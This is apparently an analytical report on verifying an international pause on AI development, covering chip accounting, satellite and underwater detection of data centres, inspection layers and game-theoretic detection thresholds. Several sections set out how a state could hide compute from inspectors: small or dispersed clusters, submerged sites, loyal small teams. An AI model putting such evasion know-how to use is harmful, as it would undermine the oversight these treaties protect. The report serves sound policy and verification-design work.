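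Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide chip monitoring into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that nobody uses a monitored chip for a violation, that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and that nobody hides a large stock of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight published proposals by task, then ask how small a facility could get before each measure stopped working. They consider only technical feasibility and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

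They expect inspectors to keep monitoring known chips and tracking new ones even if a violation comes to need far fewer chips than it does today. The search for hidden chips would fail first, so it limits q for the whole agreement, yet the eight proposals give it less attention than monitoring known sites.

### Counting chips

Chip accounting compares the number of chips ever made with the number that inspectors can trace to an owner or location. It suits new chips because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and if that failed, they could stop production.

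Chips already sold are harder to follow. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these 4.5 million chips too. About a million would still be unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

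Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has located facilities holding only 15% of the chips, about three million (this report's calculation). But it searched only for very large sites, using public sources and satellite images, so a government with sales records and its own intelligence should do better.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that if China competently diverted chips for a year before a deal, and the United States enforced the deal competently, China could begin the deal with uncounted chips making up between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. At today's stock, that is between 20,000 and 280,000 chips (own arithmetic).

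The range of computing power also implies values of q. If its two tails are equal, the forecasters see a 10% chance that China could hide more than 1.4% without leaving clear evidence. An attempt to hide that much would have a q of about 90%, and an attempt to hide 0.1% would have a q of about 10% (own arithmetic). No published estimate comes closer to a q for a secret AI programme, but these figures rest on the forecasters' judgement. They also cover only the diversion, so the chance that inspectors find the chips later would add to q.

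### Finding a data centre nobody declared

When there are no more records to check, inspectors have to look for the facilities themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a facility in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. A facility of 10,000 units draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and turns nearly all of it into heat, so inspectors can identify it by its cooling equipment.

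| Size, H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of about 2,000 m² | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial electricity customers |

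Satellites can find most of the largest facilities in the table but few of the others. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

If the program had found ten sites out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% because the sample is so small. After 30 out of 30, it could be as low as 90% (own arithmetic, both at 95% confidence). A larger problem is that nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state conceals its work, inspectors cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They call the effect of concealment highly uncertain, and caution that the 10,000 limit rests on one open-source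 analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

False alarms are a separate difficulty, because the f in the thresholds is the chance that anything in the whole country sets off an alarm. Many innocent sites use power around the clock, including 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. If a country has 1,000 such sites and the search wrongly flags each with a probability of 1% a year, it produces an average of ten false alarms a year, so f is practically 100%. To keep f at 5%, the search could wrongly flag a given site only about once in 20,000 years (own arithmetic). No satellite program is likely to be that accurate, so a flagged building would need a closer look, by inspection or otherwise, before it counts as an alarm.

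Some proposed limits would be easier to verify by satellite than others. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would forbid clusters that perform more than 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s (own arithmetic). Inspectors would have some chance of finding an undeclared cluster that large. A proposal by Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. That threshold is about 600 times smaller than the satellite limit, so checking compliance would depend almost entirely on records and informants.

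### Data centres under the sea

Water hides a data centre from satellites and cools it. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) assessed whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They reviewed the underwater data centres built so far, compared construction and maintenance underwater and on land, and made order-of-magnitude estimates of what sensors would detect.

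Such a run would need 150–200 MW. The underwater projects that Teague and colleagues reviewed are far smaller, and the newest, a partly submerged facility off Shanghai, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. They think that power and cooling are manageable at the larger scale and that repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Fixing faults in such clusters often means reconnecting or cleaning parts by hand. A state could instead install a great deal of spare equipment, but that would take a lot of money and time.

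Once running, the underwater cluster would be hard to notice. In most open coastal water, its heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3–0.5 °C. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5–20 km, usually inside the country's territorial waters, and the transformers' hum resembles that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations. Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables required, and monitors can track them by their transponders. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues conclude that a site on land would be easier to hide, underground or in an ordinary industrial building, but that some risk remains under water. They give ranges and judgements but no probability of detection.

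These findings do not fit most of the models, which assume that a violation is equally detectable at every moment. Suppose monitors have a 10% chance each month of noticing construction and a 0.5% chance each month of noticing the finished cluster. A year of building then has a 72% chance of being detected, and a year of operation a 6% chance (own arithmetic). A state that finished building before the agreement began would face only the risk of detection during operation. A single μ averaged over both phases would make the agreement look much safer against that state than it is.

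### Watching the chips that inspectors know about

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed plan for verification at declared sites. This RAND working paper draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed. It covers AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Its aim is to find methods that would protect the inspected side's models, data and code, and would work even against a state determined to cheat.

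| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common; stronger ones need new chip designs and trusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides check the traffic between chips against declared work | Not ready; some could be fitted to existing chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Measured activity must match the declared total, and trusted computers rerun part of the work | Not ready; needs sensors and separate trusted clusters |
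| Whistleblower programmes | Staff have a protected way to report violations | Nearly ready; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | In use; third parties can't easily check the results |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the three hardware layers until research on them has progressed substantially. *Introducing Plan A* is more optimistic and puts the technology for monitoring data centres one to two years away. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has the longest list of options, up to a hundred measures by Koopmanschap and Barten's count.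 Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors.

Inspectors' physical presence matters most while the technology is immature. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan starts with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips. If the inspectors can't tell what some chips are computing, the operator switches those chips off, and the inspectors only have to confirm that the chips stay off. A full pause is therefore easier to check at a declared site than a limit that forbids only some kinds of work.

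Where work does continue, the designers of an agreement can choose q instead of estimating it. Suppose inspectors pick one in every 10,000 completed computations at random and rerun it. A violator that runs 10,000 forbidden computations has a 63% chance of being caught, and one that runs 50,000 has a 99% chance (own arithmetic). This assumes that a rerun always exposes forbidden work. Baker and colleagues list whether it would as an open problem, because a state could design code and data to fool the check.

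Staff are a less predictable source of evidence. If each of 500 people on a secret project independently had a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 39%. With 100 people it would be 10% (own arithmetic). No one knows the true chance per person, and it surely varies with how a government selects its staff and treats those who talk. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about 14 years before a defector supplied strong evidence.

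### When several layers watch the same violation

Combining layers can greatly raise q. If three independent layers each detect 40% of violations, together they detect 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If the three always miss the same violations, together they detect only 40%. Most real systems would fall between these cases. The table assumes that some share of violations is hidden well enough to defeat every layer, that the layers are independent for the rest, and that each layer still detects 40% of all violations.

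| Share of violations that defeat every layer | q with three layers | q with six layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 95% |
| 10% | 75% | 87% |
| 30% | 64% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% |

(Own arithmetic.)

If the layers are fully independent, going from three to six closes most of the remaining gap in detection. If 30% of violations evade every layer, the extra three add only six percentage points to q, and no number of layers can raise q above 70%. With no false alarms, six independent layers would deter a decisive violation up to a temptation ratio g of about 20, but six layers with a 30% common blind spot would do so only up to 2.3 (own arithmetic).

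Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent". That seems reasonable for declared chips, since a flaw in a network tap has little to do with whether an employee talks, but it is less convincing for a hidden cluster. Inspectors can attach taps and sensors only to chips they have found, so a cluster they don't know about could escape both layers at once. Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence all depend on someone involved revealing the project, deliberately or carelessly, so a small, loyal staff weakens all three. Chip accounting relies on sales and production records instead, so it complements them better than another method that depends on the same people would.

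*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason for optimism about detecting violations. In ordinary computer security, a defender may lose a secret through one mistake, but a state that secretly breaks an agreement has to stay hidden while inspectors keep adding ways to find it. MIRI also argues that inspectors can tolerate small data leaks from a monitored site, which makes the defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The argument is strong for sites that inspectors can enter, but at a hidden site they can add layers of detection only if the site leaves some trace for each one to pick up.

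Layers also add false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm per period and any one of them can trigger the response, f rises to 14% with three independent layers and 26% with six (own arithmetic). Requiring a second layer to confirm an alarm reduces f but misses violations that only one layer can detect.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers have trained frontier models mostly in single large clusters because the chips exchange huge amounts of data. Methods that need less communication would make it harder to detect training by searching for large buildings. One such method, Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo, lets groups of chips work separately for longer before they combine their results (Clark 2025, *Import AI 398*). Its developers hope to see models trained on varied hardware around the world, and they call tuning and scaling the method critical next work. Clark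 expects this kind of training to become common even though it complicates policies meant to control the technology.

Spreading a project across many sites does not necessarily hide it, because inspectors need to find only one. If a project used 100 sites and inspectors had an independent 1% chance of finding each, they would find at least one 63% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per site, they would do so only 10% of the time (own arithmetic). Clymer's program missed every site below 10 MW, so the lower chance may be more realistic for satellites alone. Dispersal hinders chip accounting less, because a missing chip can be noticed regardless of the size of the building that holds it. This is a strong reason to base an agreement on tracking chips and use the search for buildings as a supplement.

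Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. If low-communication methods made large training runs practical on consumer cards, the chip count would have to cover a far larger and more scattered stock, and the concentrated supply chain would help less.

### Progress that needs few chips

Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous system requires, which makes its development harder to detect. The proposals' strict limits on a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would need around three years at peak speed to perform 10²⁷ operations and little more than a day to perform 10²⁴. If better algorithms halved the requirement every year, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in ten years (own arithmetic). *Introducing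 Plan A* concedes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement can do without trust, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

How soon that happens depends on how much research relies on large experiments, and there is little evidence on this. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of progress would run six times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power for research (80% interval 3.5 to 8). If the same relation held for larger cuts, a secret programme with 1.4% of the world's AI computing power would progress about 28 times more slowly than one with all of it (10 to 47 times across the interval). Gan's square-root rule gives about eight times (own arithmetic). On the Project's figures, a programme small enough to escape detection would also be too slow to matter for years. But the Project bases its estimate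 on an uncertain view of how fast software is improving now, and it lists the effect of limiting large experiments as a question for further research.

A violation that consists mainly of ideas would leave no missing chips and no unusual electricity use. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that secret research can look just like permitted work, and its argument is most persuasive for this kind of violation. Monitors would have to rely on evidence from people. Two of the eight proposals would track where AI researchers work, on the reasoning that a secret project has to recruit them from somewhere. Such tracking would probably reveal a large team sooner than a small one, and a small team may be enough if algorithms matter more than scale.

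### Numbers for q, μ and f

Nobody has measured the quantities needed to apply the thresholds to a secret AI programme. Clymer's test covered only unconcealed data centres, and the AI Futures Project's interval is based on judgement and modelling.

There is less evidence for μ, the detection rate, because estimating it requires knowing how long detection takes as well as how likely it is. In Gan's baseline, an average wait of 31 months was enough for restraint to hold, but the secret programme lasted a year. Monitoring at that rate would catch a 54-day training run in progress only about one time in 18 (own arithmetic). After that, inspectors would be looking for a finished model, which a government can store on a few disks. The delays of four to eight years in the arms control cases are the only observed delays of this kind, but they come from other technologies and may be too pessimistic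 for projects that need 100 MW of power.

The false-alarm rate f has no settled definition. It could differ by a factor of a thousand depending on whether an alarm means a flagged satellite image, a discrepancy in the chip count or a confirmed finding after an inspection. The AI Futures Project counts only "unambiguous evidence", which keeps f low but also lowers the detection probability q, because some real violations would produce only suspicious signs.

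Trials could replace some of this guesswork. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, in which a friendly team plays the violator and tries to defeat the system. If the team hid 20 mock violations and inspectors found 16, the estimated q would be 80%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 94%. In the model of a decisive violation without false alarms, a q at the lower end of that interval would deter violations only up to a g of about 1.3, and a q at the upper end up to about 16 (own arithmetic). Even a fairly expensive trial would therefore leave a wide range of possible answers, and a real violator would have more time, money and secrecy than the red team.

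## Using the thresholds to design verification

Designers can use the thresholds to work out how accurate monitoring would have to be for a particular violation, and which terms of an agreement would make monitoring easier. They can't compare a system's accuracy with a threshold, because nobody has measured how often monitors would catch a secret AI programme.

### Name the violation and estimate the window

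A government can break an agreement in several ways, and each gives its rival a different amount of time to respond. For example, a follower that is six months behind the leader and has a quarter of the leader's computing power could hide 4% of its chips in a secret cluster, which would give the secret programme 1% of the leader's computing power. Or it could expel the inspectors and use every chip it has.

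Gan derives a formula for the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped, if the follower relies only on its own research. With his growth rates it is

**w = (12 / ln 2) × ln[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) × 2^(−d/12) / κ].**

L is the follower's lag in months, and d is the number of months since the pause began. κ is the violating programme's research speed relative to the leader's full speed. A programme with 1% of the leader's chips has a κ of 0.1 under Gan's square-root rule, and one with 25% has a κ of 0.5.

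| Violation | Computing power relative to the leader's | Window at the start | Window after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster | 1% | 24 months | 9.5 months |
| Open seizure of all chips | 25% | 8 months | 2.4 months |

(Own arithmetic with Gan's formula.)

These windows are somewhat too long, because a follower that also learned from the leader's earlier work would catch up sooner. If confirming a finding and restarting development takes three months, that leaves about 21 months to find a hidden cluster at the start and 6.5 months to find one after two years.

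An open seizure of the chips needs no detecting, but a three-month response to it becomes too slow after about 20 months of the pause (own arithmetic). Better detectors would not help then, but a faster restart or a way to disable the chips remotely would. An agreement that budgeted only for finding hidden clusters would not protect against open seizure.

No one can estimate a window in this way for research that needs few chips, so designers should list that research as a gap instead of giving it a number.

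### Work through a range of temptations

Small changes in the payoffs can change the temptation ratio g substantially. In *Part III* of their study of AI chips with built-in compliance checks, Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate when a state would gain from a violation. They set the value of the agreement at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If victory is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state expects to gain from violating only if doing so would give it more than a 74% chance of winning. They think fast detection could keep its chance of winning below that threshold.

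The table shows the detection probability q that their condition requires if an undetected violator always wins and a timely alarm leaves it with an even chance of winning.

| Value of winning the race | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 32% | 22% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 52% | 1% |
| 2 | 95% | 89% | 51% |
| 3 | none suffices | none suffices | none suffices |

(Own arithmetic.)

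At a 10% risk, increasing the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 raises g from 1.1 to 8. A larger prize makes violating more attractive. It also makes an ordinary race more attractive, so the state has less to lose if restraint collapses. When winning is worth 3, a state would rather race than sign.

Aarne and Petrie set the value of victory at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put it between 2 and 10, and one that mainly wanted to keep what it has would put it near 1. They warn that the result is very sensitive to this choice. Across the values they consider plausible, it ranges from agreements that need almost no monitoring to agreements that would fail under any monitoring. They also note that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI, which would make violating somewhat more tempting in some cases.

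A single value of g would hide all this, so designers should calculate the required detection rate μ for several. The formula for a decisive violation, ln(1 + g)/w, gives these results for windows of 12 and three months:

| Temptation ratio, g | Required q | Findings per month, 12-month window | Average wait | Findings per month, 3-month window | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.06 | 17 months | 0.23 | 4.3 months |
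| 9 | 90% | 0.19 | 5.2 months | 0.77 | 1.3 months |
| 99 | 99% | 0.38 | 2.6 months | 1.54 | 20 days |

(Own arithmetic, without false alarms.)

Raising g from 1 to 99 makes the required rate 6.6 times as high, while cutting the window to a quarter of its length makes it four times as high. A given percentage error in the window therefore changes the required rate more than the same error in g. The window is also easier to study, because it depends on chips and research speed rather than on what leaders want. Designers should put most of their effort into estimating the window.

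If some violations escape every method, the last row may be unattainable at any budget. The laboratory results are also a reason to aim above these rates, since subjects cooperated most where restraint was a good choice even if their partner might not cooperate.

### Start from the monitoring instead

Designers who know roughly what their monitoring can do can solve the threshold for g:

**g ≤ q / (1 − q).**

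A system with a 50% chance of timely detection can support an agreement only if g is at most 1. The table also accounts for a 10% chance of a false alarm and a violator that keeps a tenth of its advantage after a timely alarm.

| Chance of timely detection, q | Largest g, ideal case | With f = 10% | Violator keeps a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 8 | 4.3 |
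| 99% | 99 | 89 | 8.2 |

(Own arithmetic.)

The two complications do about equal harm when the detector is weak, but when it is very good, nearly all the harm comes from what the violator keeps. An agreement that already has a q of 90% would gain more from a credible rule for deleting forbidden models than from raising q to 99% without one.

Suppose the monitors in the earlier example need 12 months on average to find a hidden cluster, and the response takes three months. Their system supports a g of up to 4.6 at the start of the pause, but only 0.7 two years later. To keep the original level of protection, they would have to find clusters within four months on average (own arithmetic), and if they can't, the agreement has to change.

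One way to lower the required detection rate is to lengthen the window, the time a follower needs to catch up. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends this time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity to 13.3. The longest of these windows lowers the required detection rate by about a fifth (own arithmetic). But secrecy and export controls may be hard to combine with inspections. Plan A, for instance, would make research transparent, which helps monitors but might also help a follower catch up.

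A pause could also have short terms. The leader in Gan's model is exposed only until it responds to an alarm or until the scheduled restart, whichever comes first. If the restart is scheduled after five months, a follower that needs eight months to catch up can't win by cheating. Short terms leave less time for safety research, though, and a known end date weakens any restraint that relies on future cooperation.

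Sharing the benefits differently may lower g. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions if the stronger side doesn't want to join. Suppose that victory is worth 2, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and the leader has a 60% chance of winning an open race. Racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, so it refuses an agreement worth 1. If the follower hands over benefits worth 0.16, both sides prefer the agreement to racing, and a q of 89% deters both. A much larger concession would give the follower reason to leave (own arithmetic).

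### Deterring violations and stopping them

Deterrence requires only that a violation leave the violator no better off on average. A government might also want assurance that an attempted violation would probably fail. If it tolerates a chance β that an attempt succeeds, it needs a detection probability q of 1 − β, or in Gan's continuous version a detection rate of ln(1/β)/w. The two requirements are the same when β is 1/(1 + g).

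The requirements for deterrence and assurance can be far apart. In Gan's baseline, a q of 32% deters. A government that tolerated only a 1% chance of a successful attempt would need a q of 99%, which takes a detection rate 12 times as high (own arithmetic). But assurance isn't always the stricter requirement. When g is 99, an attempt is still worthwhile even if the system stops nine out of ten, because its expected value, measured relative to racing, is ten times that of complying (own arithmetic). A designer who wants both deterrence and assurance has to meet the higher requirement.

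How small β must be depends on how likely a rival is to attempt a violation, because β is the chance that an attempt succeeds. β matters only if deterrence might fail, for example because the rival misjudges the monitoring. If a government accepts a 1% overall chance of a successful violation, β can be at most 5% when it thinks there is a 20% chance of an attempt, and at most 50% when it thinks there is a 2% chance (own arithmetic).

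This difference underlies many arguments about verification. Opponents of a treaty ask whether the other side could get away with cheating, and supporters answer that cheating wouldn't be worth the risk. Both can be right about the same system. Assurance is often much more expensive, but some measures reduce β without improving detection. If hidden chips run slowly or need foreign permission to work, more attempts to cheat fail even when nobody detects them.

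### Why the number is not a forecast

Meeting every requirement above is not enough to conclude that an agreement will probably last, because the payoffs behind the requirements are assumptions and mutual racing usually remains an equilibrium as well. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that formal deduction cannot show which understandings rivals will reach, any more than it can prove that a joke is funny. A threshold can rule out some agreements, but whether two governments settle on one of the others depends on their history, their signals and what each expects of the other.

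Governments also act on the detection probability they perceive. If the true q is 90% but a rival believes it is 60%, the system deters that rival only up to a g of 1.5 instead of 9 (own arithmetic). Publishing trial results can correct this belief but may also teach a violator how to hide. Keeping the methods secret helps inspectors catch violators but does not deter a government that underestimates the inspectors. The sensible compromise is to publish how often mock violators were caught and keep the detection methods secret.

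Agencies within a government can also have different incentives from the country as a whole. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that factors beyond simple payoffs influence government decisions, and that private firms and other states also take part in the race. Suppose g is 1 for the country as a whole, so a q of 50% is enough to deter it. An agency that would receive the whole benefit of a secret advance but bear only a tenth of the loss from a collapse has a g of 10, and deterring it takes a q of 91% (own arithmetic). If the agency can start a project without the head of government's approval, its temptation ratio is the relevant one.

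### Fables, maps and false precision

Some game theorists would reject using model thresholds to design verification. Ariel Rubinstein, one of the best known, wrote in the journal Economica that he never regarded a model as "a tool for prediction" or as something to test or calibrate, and that he came to see economic models as fables. In an interview, *Ariel Rubinstein on Game Theory* (2014), he called it an illusion that game theory can be applied to situations as complicated as nuclear deterrence. He said a good fable can offer a new insight but can't advise anyone on how to reach an agreement between the West and Iran. Moav (2010) reports in *A Theoretician's Quarrel with Theory* that Rubinstein usually opens his lectures by saying that economic theory offers nothing on the core of the topic.

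Calculating detection rates for a pact between Washington and Beijing is very close to the use he rejects, and his objection has force. Gan calculates that a pause would end in month 18.9, but if one assumed cost is doubled, no pause can begin. Readers remember the figure and forget that it depends on that assumption. Mathematical notation makes this worse because it makes guesses about what leaders want look like measurements.

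The political scientists Kevin Clarke and David Primo defend a more practical view in *A Model Discipline* (2012). They compare models to maps, which are neither true nor false but more or less useful for a purpose. An underground map distorts distances, but passengers can still use it to find the right train. Abraham and colleagues similarly present their model as a neutral way for policymakers to compare strategies. The model isn't fully neutral, because assuming two identical countries with the same information already determines much of the result. But two officials who disagree about the danger of AI can put their own figures into the same formula and see whether their disagreement matters.

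Rubinstein might accept this use of thresholds. In *The best books on Game Theory*, he tells Roell that game theory consists of models and concepts meant to capture how we think about strategic situations. A threshold can do that for people negotiating an agreement. In the dispute over three or seven test-ban inspections, it would have shown the two sides how far apart their estimates of the Soviet gain from cheating were, though it would not have predicted what Khrushchev would do.

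Designers have to decide in any case how many inspectors to hire, how many computations to rerun and how quickly a finding must reach the other government. Without a model, officials may repeat the mistake of 1977, when the American criteria for nuclear safeguards had no analysis behind them. The case for using a threshold is therefore stronger than the case against it, as long as its users treat it as a way to find inconsistent plans. Rubinstein's criticism would apply in full if they used it to justify signing a treaty because the calculated q exceeds the required one by two points.

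### Which results survive different assumptions

One way to separate insight from false precision is to change an assumption and see whether the conclusion holds. Cavounidis and colleagues do this formally for the discount factor δ, using a criterion that David Blackwell proposed in 1962 for decision problems. In a Blackwell equilibrium, the same strategies remain optimal for every discount factor above some cut-off, so nobody needs to know the exact value of δ.

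The single-alarm trigger passes this test. With g = 1, a false-alarm probability f of 5% and a q of 30%, it sustains restraint at every δ above 0.83 (own arithmetic). Cavounidis and colleagues add that when the player is a country or a party, members who differ in patience still agree that the strategy is best, as long as all are patient enough. For example, a finance ministry with a δ of 0.85 and a security council with a δ of 0.95 would both want to comply.

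The test is harder to pass as monitoring gets worse. If each side sees the other's actions perfectly, most agreements that patient players could sustain remain possible. With noisy public signals and no shared random device, strategies that rely on calculated randomising almost always fail. With private signals whose errors are unrelated, only permanent racing survives in the prisoner's dilemma. Strategies that keep a rival indifferent fail because a slightly different δ destroys the indifference. Cavounidis and colleagues call unrelated errors a special case, so the result does not rule out every agreement based on national intelligence. Designers still have a strong reason to prefer public findings, although students in the laboratory cooperated about as much without them.

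The Blackwell test varies only patience. According to Cavounidis and colleagues, Olivier Gossner studied strategies that must also withstand small changes in the payoffs, and found that complete plans of this kind usually don't exist. Designers can run a rougher check by solving the threshold for g to find how large g could become before the agreement failed. The test also doesn't cover governments whose δ is below the cut-off, which may include two powers that expect the race to end within a few years.

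Several conclusions hold across very different models. An alarm deters only if it is more likely after a violation than after compliance, a greater temptation requires better detection, and a late response makes a good detector less effective. The size of these effects varies much more between models. False alarms raise the required q far more if cheating brings a gain each period than if one violation decides the race. Some effects even change direction. More frequent reports help with alarms and hurt with confirmations, and a larger prize can shorten Gan's pause or make it easier to sustain. Designers should establish which model fits their case before relying on these less stable results.

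### How to report a threshold

A threshold without its conditions is easy to misuse. Anyone who publishes one should follow a few rules:

1. **Say which violation it covers and how long the response window is.** A q of 90% per year and a q of 90% within three months are different requirements.
2. **Define the alarm.** State whether it means a flagged image or a finding that both sides accept, and give f for the same event and the same period as q.
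3. **Describe the response.** Give the time it takes and the share of the advantage a caught violator would keep, and explain why the responding government would carry out the threat.
4. **Name the strategies it applies to.** If the calculation covers only a trigger set off by one alarm, failing it doesn't rule out other rules.
5. **Give a range.** Show the result for several values of g and, where δ matters, of δ. Drop digits that the inputs can't support.
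6. **Keep deterrence and assurance apart.** Report the q that makes violating unprofitable next to the chance that an attempt would still succeed.
7. **List what would change the result, and set a date for recalculating it.** Growth in hidden computing power, better algorithms and new evidence from trials all belong on the list.
8. **Don't convert it into a probability that the agreement will hold.**

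For the hidden cluster, a report that followed these rules might read as follows. "The rival is six months behind and secretly uses 1% of the leader's computing power. Monitors take 12 months on average to find the project, and the response takes three. One public finding triggers a race. There are no false findings, and a caught violator keeps nothing. Under these assumptions, monitoring can deter a violation if the temptation ratio is below about 5 at the start and below about 0.7 after two years. An attempt at the start would still succeed about one time in six, and one after two years more than half the time. Nobody has measured the 12-month figure. If it were 24 months, the limits would fall to about 1.4 and 0.3. Recalculate every six months, and at once if a much smaller cluster becomes enough to catch up." (Own arithmetic.)
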